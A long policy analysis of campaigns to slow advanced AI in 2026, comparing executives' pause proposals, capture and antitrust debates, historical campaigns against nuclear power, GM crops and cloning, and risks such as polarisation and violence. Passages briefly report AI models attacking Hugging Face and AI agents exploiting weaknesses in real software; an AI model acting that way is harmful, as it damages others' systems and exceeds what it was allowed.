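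The table compares these proposals with those of two campaign groups.

| Proposal | Would work on the most capable systems stop? | Who decides when it can continue? |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Yes, for the most dangerous systems | Independent evaluators |
| Stop the AI Race | Only if every major company agrees | The companies |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | No, but governments would prepare ways to slow it | Left open |
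| Amodei, November | Only where the government blocks training, with a wait between generations | The government |
| Altman and Brockman | Only at each agreed limit, until safeguards are adequate | Left open |

Amodei's plan is the closest of the insiders' proposals to a binding slowdown, because it would give a government a veto. Altman and Brockman's plan could be stricter if the companies set low limits and outsiders judged the safeguards. If the companies judged their own safeguards, the plan would resemble the responsible scaling policies that Hubinger defended in 2023. Brockman has also been one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, which is a reason for caution.

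### Campaigners or technology?

Most of the evidence suggests that the companies were persuaded by the technology itself rather than by campaigners. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the momentum to a summer of "extraordinary yet unsettling leaps in capabilities". A CNN report carried by ABC7 Los Angeles linked the timing to a security incident at OpenAI. Signatories gave similar reasons. Stephanie Chan wrote that the speed of progress had repeatedly surprised her over a decade in AI, and Dawn Song cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software.

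Fortune (2026) reported that government officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, after the earlier restrictions on Anthropic's models. Companies facing such sudden orders have a commercial reason to prefer a predictable system, even if they aren't afraid of AI.

In September, insiders seem to have influenced the campaigns more than the campaigns influenced them. Jacob Coxon resigned and Evan Hubinger gave his warning on 8 September. Two days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we need to slow down", and Amodei's essay followed within the week. The surge of recruits to PauseAI UK came after the first warnings, and Irreplaceable put quotations from all four men on its walkout page.

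Campaigners may still have had an indirect effect. They had spent years arguing that companies could slow down together, and Stop the AI Race marched past the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic 17 days before the employees' letter appeared. By November, executives had also seen AI money become embarrassing in the elections. But nobody has shown that any of this changed an executive's mind. Researchers could test this by asking signatories, in confidence, what first persuaded them and whether they would have signed a year earlier.

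### The charge of capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). This happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. A rich company can pay for safety assessments and outside tests more easily than a small rival trying to catch up. Many of the people who dismissed Coxon's warning had the same suspicion.

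The strictest parts of Amodei's plan count against this explanation, because a company that leads the race has the most to lose from a compulsory wait or from a government that can stop its training. The explanation would be more convincing if Anthropic's own staff could write the tests or choose the evaluators. The details of the plan will therefore matter more than Amodei's motives, and campaigners can support the power to block training while opposing any role for companies in choosing who uses that power. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* includes a principle against companies having undue influence over their own rules, and its signatories include Mustafa Suleyman, who has led Microsoft's AI division.

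Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, accuses AI companies of capturing the AI safety community by making its researchers afraid to criticise them. He repeated the accusation when Paul Christiano, one of the most influential safety researchers, joined OpenAI's board shortly after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Ngo predicted that the appointment would mainly help OpenAI deflect criticism, and gave up his membership of the shared offices where many of Christiano's colleagues work.

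Ngo's evidence includes his own behaviour at OpenAI, where he writes that he often made excuses for conduct that contradicted the company's stated goals because he feared getting on the wrong side of its executives. When the board tried to dismiss Altman in 2023, several senior safety researchers pushed to bring him back because they were scared of losing influence. Others kept quiet because they feared their non-disparagement agreements. Ngo could not find any critical comment about OpenAI by Christiano from the years he first worked there.

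This testimony is valuable, but it comes from one former employee and mostly concerns earlier years. Hubinger and Gao both warned publicly of the danger in 2026 while working for AI companies, so working for one does not always stop people from speaking out. Insiders can also learn about problems that outsiders never see, and a board member may be able to stop something that a protester cannot. Ngo quotes someone who accepted that people in these jobs often rationalise, but who saw no great alternative. Ngo also calls Christiano a brilliant researcher and considers him far more morally serious than OpenAI's executives.

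Warning about AI in general is easier than criticising an employer. Ngo complained that Christiano talked about humanity losing control but expressed only excitement about OpenAI. In their letter, the employees blame competitive pressure and do not accuse any company of wrongdoing. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said after resigning that neither was acting responsibly. Campaigners could look for criticism this specific when judging how independent an insider is.

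Safety researchers also disagree about whether worried employees should resign. One proposal was for them to stay, refuse to do harmful work, agitate internally and give away their salaries. Ngo objects that outsiders can verify a resignation but can't easily check any of this, and that people who keep their large salaries lose credibility. However, the company can replace an employee who resigns with somebody less worried.

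Ngo sees a similar danger in PauseAI, which objects to personal attacks, says the leaders of PauseAI US alienate people who disagree, and wants to make it easy for safety researchers to change their minds about a pause. Ngo thinks the researchers lost their independence from the companies through this same fear of alienating people, although he accepts that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US may have gone too far the other way. Both groups could avoid part of the problem by criticising people's actions rather than their characters, but Ngo thinks judgements of character are necessary too.

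### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers may then get less and pay more. Companies can reach the same opinion independently, and they can usually lobby the government together. The subscribers would therefore need to show that the executives had agreed to limit production, which is hard to do from public statements alone. But even a weak case may lead a company's lawyers to keep its executives from discussing the subject with rivals.

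Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could talk with each other about safety. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The suit exposes a weakness in Stop the AI Race's demand that the head of each company promise to pause if all the others do. Such promises would look much more like an agreement than anything the executives had said by September. Altman and Brockman's proposal for limits agreed between companies has the same problem. Under a law like the one Amodei outlined, companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another. The law would also bind any American company that refused to join a voluntary deal.

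## What earlier campaigns against technologies achieved

*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) points to several technologies that governments or universities restrained after protests. It disagrees with Mustafa Suleyman's argument in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that useful technologies spread whatever people do to hold them back, and that slowing AI is therefore not a real option. Cases of restraint after protests bear on whether organised supporters can change what politicians do, but they are hard to interpret because accidents, rising costs and weak demand also slow technologies down.

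Harrison estimated how many percentage points protest added to the chance of each outcome. An estimate of 30 points could mean that protest raised the chance from 20% to 50%. These are informed guesses. Harrison spent only a few hours on most of the cases and has taken part in AI protests.

### Nuclear power

In the 1970s, local residents and environmentalists in many rich countries tried to stop nuclear power stations with lawsuits, marches and site occupations. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb compared the results in 18 countries up to the Chernobyl accident in 1986. For each country, Kolb took the number of reactors the industry intended to run and estimated what share it had to give up.

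Stronger anti-nuclear movements did not achieve more. The French movement brought 40,000 to 60,000 people to a demonstration at Malville in 1977, but the government hardly changed its plans. Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway had only moderately strong movements, and none of these countries ever introduced nuclear power. Campaigners did best where politicians disagreed about nuclear power, where the public was hostile to it, and where the country had no reactors yet. Kolb argues that existing reactors matter because a government that has already paid for them is reluctant to abandon them, so opponents can only obstruct new ones through courts, referendums or regional governments. The three conditions tended to occur together, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered.

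German anti-nuclear campaigners mostly caused delays. Their lawsuits permanently closed only one plant, but lengthened construction and made officials stricter about safety. Kolb cites an estimate that the delays raised the cost of German nuclear electricity from 6.1 to 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour. Demand for electricity then grew more slowly than forecast, and companies cancelled many of the delayed plants.

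Economic trouble also explains much of the decline of nuclear power in the United States. Orders for reactors fell from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Time blamed building costs that had more than doubled and slower growth in demand. *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?* (Koomey, 2013) also concludes that the accident was not the main cause. Opponents may have contributed to the building costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) shows that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with pro-environmental politics, while coal plants did not.

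Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, compared yearly counts of American protests with policy a year later, using data from 1975 to 1995. Anti-nuclear protest had no measurable effect by itself. Growth in nuclear generation slowed only after protest and public opposition had both been high at the same time, and that result is based on 16 yearly observations.

The slowdown lasted for decades and probably caused many deaths, because coal often replaced nuclear power. Some leading American environmentalists had openly preferred coal. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, large protests and the threat of losing state elections to the Greens pushed Chancellor Angela Merkel towards closing Germany's reactors, and the last one shut in 2023. Harrison credits protest with 10 to 30 points of that decision. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha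 found that coal and imported electricity made up most of the shortfall. They estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports a much larger estimate, by economists, that the Chernobyl accident led to 389 fewer nuclear plants worldwide and the loss of 318 million years of life in democracies. This assumes that construction would otherwise have followed its earlier trend, which is doubtful because American orders had dried up seven years before the accident. The same research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, also reports that democracies that delayed new plants kept older, less safe ones running for longer. That finding matters more for AI, because a rule that blocked new AI models but left older, less secure ones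 in use could do similar harm.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops had no disaster to point to. Scientists produced the first GM plant in 1982, and a few years later most Europeans still knew nothing about the technology. In *Go Mobilize Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI*, Harrison examined what changed, drawing on 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six historians.

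Environmental and consumer groups joined with farmers and religious organisations to oppose GM crops. Between 1996 and 1999, public opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had alarmed people, although neither involved GM crops. The protests were small, and Harrison found none in the late 1990s with tens of thousands of people, but they attracted cameras. In one, activists dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's headquarters.

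By the spring of 1999, campaigners had got all the major supermarkets to remove GM ingredients from their products. Several national governments had banned crops that the European Union had approved, and in June five of them refused to approve any more. Harrison dates the resulting moratorium from 1999 to 2002, though the EU did not approve another GM crop until 2004. The effect on farming lasted longer, and in 2018 European farmers grew fewer than 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

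Harrison gives protest 30 to 50 points of credit for the moratorium. That seems reasonable, because opinion moved quickly without an accident and despite a determined industry. But the campaigners had unusual advantages. GM food offered shoppers little except slightly lower prices, Green parties were in several governments, and EU rules let a few countries block everyone else. The campaign kept the crops out of one region while they spread in others. Its success doesn't show that the crops were dangerous, and Harrison considers the worries about AI more legitimate.

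### The nuclear weapons freeze

In 1980 the American arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups and churches took up the idea. Several million people signed petitions, voters in nine states passed referendums, and a demonstration in New York in June 1982 drew an estimated one million people. The House of Representatives passed a resolution supporting the proposal.

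Neither government froze its arsenal. But President Reagan, who had suggested that the Soviets were manipulating the protesters, began telling the protesters "I'm with you". In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Treaties to reduce them followed in 1987 and 1991. Harrison credits protest with 20 to 40 points of Reagan's change of position, but only 5 to 15 points of the treaties. The lower figure makes sense because Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, had his own reasons to want cuts.

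Giugni's data also suggest that the peace movement changed what politicians said more than what they did. Years with more peace protests tended to be followed by more pro-peace statements from politicians, but also by faster growth in defence spending. The protests are unlikely to have caused that growth, since Reagan's military build-up probably provoked them and then continued. Spending is also an imperfect measure of the campaign's success, because the campaign wanted an agreement with Moscow, so the result doesn't rule out some influence on the treaties.

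Giugni writes that political elites soon co-opted the movement, and it declined as fast as it had grown. The sociologist David Meyer describes a longer pattern in which nuclear weapons occasionally attract mass protest but are mostly left to experts. A movement against a military technology may therefore have only a few years to win something binding.

Protesters in Soviet Kazakhstan won more concrete results. In 1989 the poet Olzhas Suleimenov led a movement that forced the authorities to cancel 11 of that year's 18 planned nuclear tests. The test site closed two years later.

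### Human reproductive cloning

Governments restricted human cloning before anyone had built a mass movement against it. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning people, and in January 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty against human cloning. Most of the organised opposition came from scientists, ethicists and religious leaders.

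The restraint has lasted almost 30 years, although the rules are incomplete. Negotiators at the United Nations failed to agree on a binding treaty, partly because some countries also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research. The General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration in 2005. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but never provided evidence.

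Cloning was also dangerous and few people wanted it. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a doctor with a similar success rate would have put many women through failed pregnancies. Most infertile couples had better options. A government hoping for a competitive advantage would have had to wait about 20 years for a cloned child to start work, whereas AI companies can sell a new model as soon as they have trained it.

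Governments acted on cloning without a strong constituency behind them, as da Rui and Fournes concede, so the case is a weaker argument for funding PauseAI. It suggests that persuading scientists and officials can be enough when hardly anyone stands to lose money.

Besides cloning, Grace's examples of restraint include a moratorium that biologists organised on some of the first experiments in combining DNA. In another example, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of them an earlier vaccine would have saved. Experts and officials can evidently be too cautious even without public pressure.

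### Outdoor tests of solar geoengineering

Some scientists want to study whether spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the Earth. Campaigners helped stop the two best-known outdoor experiments before either released anything.

The first was SPICE, a British project announced in September 2011. The researchers postponed their test later that month, the same day the ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies, published an open letter against it. More than 50 organisations eventually signed the letter. The researchers cancelled the test in 2012, but their chief scientist blamed a conflict of interest, because several engineers on the project had applied for a patent on a balloon. Harrison credits protest with only 10 to 30 points.

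Harvard University's project, SCoPEx, is a clearer success for campaigners. Its researchers planned a flight over northern Sweden to test their equipment without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, joined Swedish environmental groups in a letter demanding that Harvard cancel the flight. About a month later, the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold. It never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. Harrison estimates 30 to 60 points here, mainly because the decision came so soon after the letter. Newspapers liked the story of Indigenous groups opposing a rich American university backed by Bill Gates.

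Universities mostly avoided such experiments afterwards, but people with less to lose went ahead. A start-up called Make Sunsets released small amounts of sulphur from balloons in Mexico in 2022, and an independent British researcher carried out two secret releases with equipment costing less than $1,000. In 2025 a British government agency announced funding for new outdoor experiments. The campaigns therefore paused formal research for roughly a decade. It's unclear whether that was good, because if governments eventually need to cool the planet in an emergency, they will know less about how to do it safely.

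### How AI compares

The table sets the most advanced AI in late 2026 beside the five cases. The entries are rough judgements.

| Technology | Developers | Military value | Visible harm | Ease of checking | Profits at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Utilities and a few manufacturers | Some, through links to weapons | Major accidents | Easy | Large |
| GM crops in Europe | A few seed companies | None | None clearly shown | Fairly easy | Large abroad, small in Europe |
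| Nuclear weapons | Mainly two governments | Very high | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Difficult but possible | Large for contractors |
| Human cloning | A few laboratories | Very low | Deaths and defects in animals | Difficult | Almost none |
| Geoengineering tests | A few university teams | Low | None | Easy for large tests only | Almost none |
| Advanced AI | A few large companies | High | Hacking incidents, but no mass deaths | Large data centres are visible, but research is easier to hide | Very large |

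Cloning and geoengineering tests were the easiest to stop, and they resemble AI least. Leading AI developers are few and depend on large data centres, which should help campaigners. But geoengineering shows how a norm can restrain prominent institutions while smaller groups carry on. This would be a serious problem if dangerous AI became cheap to build.

Kolb's finding about sunk costs is discouraging because companies have already spent enormous sums on AI and customers rely on it. It is less discouraging for a ban limited to superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. Such a ban would be more like Denmark's decision never to start using nuclear power than Germany's decision to give it up. The comparison is imperfect because companies can use the same data centres for current products and for more dangerous research.

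Rich industries sometimes lose to campaigns against their technologies. Germany closed its reactors even though a law passed in 2010 had promised energy companies about €73 billion in extra profits. American biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and Monsanto spent $5 million on one European advertising campaign. In 2023 Harrison was encouraged that AI companies were probably spending less, but Leading the Future alone has since raised about as much as the American biotechnology companies spent. Harrison's main reason for pessimism, that AI protesters had few political allies, has also weakened, because they now have some in Congress and the British Parliament.

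AI is also more useful to ordinary people than GM food was. Harrison replies that governments could restrict the training of future models and let people keep the ones they already use. That would weaken the objection, though it would not help users who were counting on better models.

Companies may also come to support restrictions on a product if they can sell a substitute. DuPont supported the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, partly because it expected to profit from substitutes. AI companies have no obvious substitute for their most advanced models.

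A technology's military value may be the hardest obstacle for a campaign against it. Harrison argues that geopolitics need not override protest, and points out that Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme and Kazakhstan its arsenal after public opposition. But Swedish leaders had concluded that a small arsenal would deter little and cost too much, and Kazakhstan received American money and technical help to disarm. Neither government thought it was giving up a decisive advantage, whereas many people in Washington would think they were if they paused AI. *Social Protest and Policy Change*, a study of ecology, anti-nuclear and peace movements in three countries, similarly found that protest helped when movements had political allies and favourable public opinion, on issues that did not threaten powerful people too seriously.

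### What a few cases can support

Harrison looked for technologies that people had restrained and for protests that might have been responsible. This is a sensible way to find out how protest can work, but it leaves out most of the failures. Suppose nuclear power, GM crops and geoengineering count as three successes. The success rate would be 30% if campaigners have opposed ten comparable technologies, but only 3% if they have opposed 100. Nobody has compiled a full list of the technologies they opposed, so a donor cannot use these cases to estimate how likely a campaign against AI is to succeed.

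Suleyman's examples may mislead in the opposite direction. He looked mainly at technologies that became useful throughout the economy, such as the printing press, and asked whether anyone had stopped them permanently. Harrison objects that lone inventors developed many of these, whereas a few large companies build advanced AI. Permanence is also the wrong standard for a pause. Suleyman himself writes that the Ottoman Empire did without a printing press until 1727, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg, and a much shorter delay would satisfy campaigners who want time for safety research.

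Even a complete list would not show what caused the outcomes. A reviewer of *Social Protest and Policy Change* pointed out that the events that provoke a movement also change public opinion and put pressure on institutions directly. Fukushima, for instance, would have frightened German voters even if nobody had marched. Kolb did more than most researchers to solve these problems by including countries where movements failed or hardly existed. Many earlier studies had repeatedly examined France, Germany, Sweden and the United States. But Kolb still had to leave out eight countries for lack of good studies in English, and judge what each country would have built without protest.

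The cases show that people can slow a profitable technology. They are weaker evidence that a larger movement would slow AI, because in the 18 countries Kolb studied, the size of the movement predicted outcomes less well than whether politicians were already divided.

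## How seeking influence can backfire

Campaigns against earlier technologies sometimes did damage even when they succeeded. In Germany, for example, coal replaced some of the nuclear power that campaigners had opposed. A campaign against AI could do damage even if it achieved nothing, by making outsiders distrust everyone who warns about AI, persuading a government to build superintelligence before its rivals do, making the subject partisan, or attracting someone violent.

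### Suspicion of people who seek power

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (July 2024), Richard Ngo called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking". He meant that its members tend to do things that greatly increase their power, whatever their motives. They raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students, and favour people who already worry about AI for jobs and grants. Ngo accepted that getting anything done requires some of this. But he thought the AI safety community did it more than most advocacy groups, because its members feel unusual urgency, judge actions by their consequences and have focused on elites.

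Ngo's second claim was that the rest of the world has strong defences against groups that seek influence. Outsiders can't easily check anyone's motives, so they look at who would end up with more power. His examples of the resulting backlash include attacks on billionaire funding, conspiratorial press coverage, complaints about "whose values" AI would follow, and a rival movement that wants to speed up open-source AI. He also expected the struggle to intensify once people see that control over AI is worth having, because those who are extremely good at winning power will join in and safety advocates will find it harder to compete.

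Ngo suggested two remedies. One was to put more effort into legitimacy, for example by informing the public and designing ways to stop AI from concentrating power. The other was to care less about whether decision-makers already fear AI and more about whether they are competent, since events will alarm them soon enough. He later warned that people who believe it is their job to *ensure* that AI goes well will try to control others, and that when this provokes resistance, they will become more worried and try to control others even more.

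Ngo was working at OpenAI when he wrote this, and added a disclaimer after readers complained that he hadn't mentioned it. One of them replied that OpenAI was seeking far more power than any company in history, and that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was people trying to stop it. Ngo's job was a real conflict of interest, although he had written that AI companies also seek power and provoke hostility by doing so. Nobody has measured whether AI safety seeks power more than other movements do, and another reader doubted Ngo's comparison, asking whether the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society really sought power less. Ngo replied that he had compared AI safety only with most other advocacy groups, and that any two movements are hard to compare.

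Some backlash is also unavoidable. One commenter pointed out that environmentalists met resistance because they wanted polluters to pay for damage. A slowdown would likewise cost AI companies money, however campaigners asked for it.

Another reply was that people who ask a government to act gain almost no power themselves. Ngo answered that most proposals for regulating AI would let safety advocates decide which models companies may release. This applies to a licensing body that recruits its experts from the safety community, but much less to a nurse who writes to her MP. Ngo's argument is therefore a fairly weak objection to grassroots groups, because anyone can join them and they mainly inform the public. It is a stronger objection to the safety donors who spent $48 million on the 2026 elections.

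### Did the warnings start the race?

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) makes the more serious accusation that people who warned about superintelligence helped create the companies now racing to build it. In 2013, Landau-Taylor asked two leaders of the early movement, including the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whether raising awareness might speed up the research they feared. By this account, both thought it entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh this risk.

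Much of the evidence consists of personal and financial links:

- **DeepMind.** Peter Thiel, its first investor, gave money to the institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn also invested early.
- **OpenAI.** Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped to found OpenAI months later. In 2017 Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to it in return for a board seat.
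- **Anthropic.** Its founders left OpenAI in 2021 and gave concerns about AI safety as their reason.
- **Staff.** From 2015 to 2022, effective altruist leaders openly supported recruitment for these companies, and invited their heads to recruit at conferences.

These links make it hard to deny that the warnings influenced who built advanced AI. They do not show how much later it would have arrived without the warnings, and Landau-Taylor does not estimate this. Google set up a deep-learning team in 2011. A university group in Toronto produced the image-recognition system that won over much of the industry in 2012, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. None of them needed a warning about extinction to see that the work was valuable. But OpenAI showed how far language models would improve with more computing power, and the success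 of ChatGPT made its rivals hurry. Without OpenAI, the race might have begun a few years later, a delay about as long as many campaigners hope to gain from a pause.

The warnings also produced most of the field of AI safety, including the researchers who now tell governments about the danger. Anyone who blames the early movement for the AI race should also give it some credit for this, though nobody knows which effect was larger.

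Besides warning about AI, early advocates invested in AI companies, funded one and supplied staff. PauseAI does none of this, so it can avoid much of the harm that Landau-Taylor describes, though it will find it harder to avoid telling ambitious people that AI will be enormously powerful.

Landau-Taylor also doubts that delay would help, arguing that American government has become less competent over the decades and that a delay of five or ten years could leave a worse administration in charge when superintelligence arrives. Landau-Taylor would rather repair institutions in general. But campaigners want time for safety research and for ways to verify compliance with a treaty, as well as for better politicians. In January 2025, Landau-Taylor also saw no particular reason to expect superintelligence soon. That view was harder to maintain by July 2026, when more than 1,100 AI company employees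 warned that their employers might be close to automating AI research. If they are right, there may not be enough time to repair the civil service first.

### A government that is only half alarmed

If campaigners convince the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future, Landau-Taylor expects the government to pay for military AI research, as it did with other powerful technologies. The same researchers would then build the same systems in government laboratories.

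One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum describes this danger as a valley. A government that knows little about superintelligence may still slow AI because voters are worried about jobs and children. A government that fully understands the danger of superintelligence may seek a treaty. A government in the valley between them understands that superintelligence could give one country a decisive advantage, but not that the country building it could lose control, so it sees China as the threat and speeds up. The writer's historical example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which failed even though both sides recognised how dangerous nuclear weapons were.

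Grace's game shows how this could happen. In it, a government that builds AI alone loses one unit and then wins or loses ten. If the government puts the danger at 10%, building is worth (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 10) − 1 = 7. Suppose a campaign persuades it that the danger is 30% and that the stakes are three times as high. Building is now worth (0.7 × 30) − (0.3 × 30) − 1 = 11, so the government is more frightened but has more reason to build. If the campaign had raised the government's estimate of the danger to 50%, building would be worth −1, and the government would hold off if it trusted its rival to do the same.

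American policy in 2026 does not clearly support either view. The government restricted Anthropic's models in June partly because it feared Chinese access, which fits the view that it worries mainly about a rival. But the restrictions held back American products, and the government later delayed one of OpenAI's too. It has neither taken over AI research, which Landau-Taylor expected it to do, nor limited the development of more powerful systems.

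Campaigners can reduce the risk by explaining that the first country to build superintelligence may also be the first to lose control of it. They could also test their messages on officials or voters, and ask afterwards whether people want the government to stop superintelligence or win the race to build it. A message that raised support for both would be bad, even if many people shared it.

### Polarisation and ridicule

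A later reviewer of Ngo's 2024 argument thought he had missed a bigger problem, which is that American voters increasingly sort themselves into two parties that disagree about everything. The reviewer expected any subject important enough to win votes to divide them too. Campaigners need voters to care about AI, so on this view they cannot avoid the risk of polarising it without changing the electoral system.

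In the polls of September 2026, the share of Democrats worried about AI's speed and its risks was more than 20 percentage points higher than the share of Republicans. But more than half of Republicans also thought AI was developing too fast, so the parties were not on opposite sides.

One month of polling cannot show whether the gap is growing or whether campaigners contributed to it. Republicans may be more relaxed about AI while their party is in charge of it, in which case a Democratic president could narrow the gap or reverse it. Climate change is a discouraging precedent. In the late 1990s, Gallup found that Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say global warming had already begun, but by 2008 the gap was more than 30 percentage points.

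Polarisation would be especially harmful to a treaty. The US Senate can approve one only with a two-thirds majority, or 67 votes if every senator takes part, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. A president could make an agreement without the Senate, but a successor from the other party could abandon it. An ordinary law needs fewer votes, so a party that won the presidency and Congress might pass one alone, though the other party could repeal it after returning to power.

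Campaigners face attacks from both the right and the left. David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture came from the right, and in April 2026 another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, wrote that "the doomers" should look at what they had helped to incite. On the left, some researchers who study AI's present harms distrust a movement with rich donors and an interest in the distant future. The philosopher Émile Torres has called effective altruism "sort of a cult". But Transformer named Torres as one of Stop AI's most prominent supporters, so people who scorn the AI safety community may still want to stop AI.

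Ridicule has already affected what the movement calls itself. According to Landau-Taylor, people who feared extinction first used the name "AI safety", then switched to "AI alignment" when others with smaller worries adopted it, and lost that name in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky's replacement, "AI notkilleveryoneism", did not catch on. The only name that everybody understands is "AI doomers", which their opponents invented. The names PauseAI and Humans in Control at least describe a demand, which makes them harder for hostile commentators to ridicule.

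### Violence

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that callers had told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to kill people at the company's offices. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reprinted a statement in which Stop AI accused him of assaulting a member who had refused him access to money. The group had already warned the authorities and AI companies. Kirchner disappeared, and Goldman reported in April 2026 that he was still missing.

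On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home, injuring nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters that morning. Federal officials alleged that he was carrying a document about humanity's "impending extinction" and killing Altman, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty. In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported new details about his mental health.

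The television station KRDO reported that the suspect had spent time in online communities that discuss AI risk. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and described his contact with the group. He had posted 34 messages on its public Discord server in about two years. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. He had no role in PauseAI and attended none of its events. After the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages as part of a routine ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. Stop AI said he had once asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after being told it would.

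Threats have continued. San Francisco police have responded to several against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal. In September, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) described an attack on a laboratory by people who left graffiti calling on others to burn data centres.

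Many of the threats concern data centres and have no obvious link to extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. He found a note reading "No data centers", though police had not announced a suspect or a motive. Researchers at Princeton counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI or data centres. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies extremism, found that most violent rhetoric was about attacking data centres, and that local officials were often the targets of abusive campaigns. It also quoted a researcher who expects threats to shift towards these officials as executives improve their security. Gliha and Freeman's *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (2026) says that police were arresting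 residents at public meetings by September. Groups that recruit from data-centre disputes need to know how angry some of those disputes have become.

### Who is responsible?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed PauseAI and Stop AI for years, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious people without calling for violence. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* made a similar argument about Kirchner, who had said that letting OpenAI continue was like allowing everyone on Earth to be murdered. Someone who takes that comparison literally may conclude that violence is self-defence.

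Other people blame the industry. Altman and other executives have also said that AI might cause disaster or mass unemployment. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026), experts said that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing groups that want regulation with those that want to destroy technology. He thought ignoring peaceful critics could feed resentment.

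A few cases aren't enough to show how much warnings contribute to violence. Even if each person who hears a warning is very unlikely to turn violent because of it, a larger audience means more expected attackers. If 50 million people hear that AI may kill everyone, and one in ten million reacts violently, there will be five attackers. Campaigners can't remove this risk by choosing milder words if the danger is as great as they think, but they can say whenever they give the warning that violence is wrong and would not stop AI.

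PauseAI argues that frightened people are more dangerous when they are alone, and that an organised movement gives them something peaceful to do and other people to restrain them. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, made the same argument after the attack. The argument is plausible but untested, and both groups have an interest in believing it. A moderator's warning may end a conversation without making anyone safer. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, did not blame the safety community but said preventing radicalisation must be "an active, ongoing effort". That could mean training volunteers to notice when someone is becoming desperate, and deciding beforehand who will contact that person or the police.

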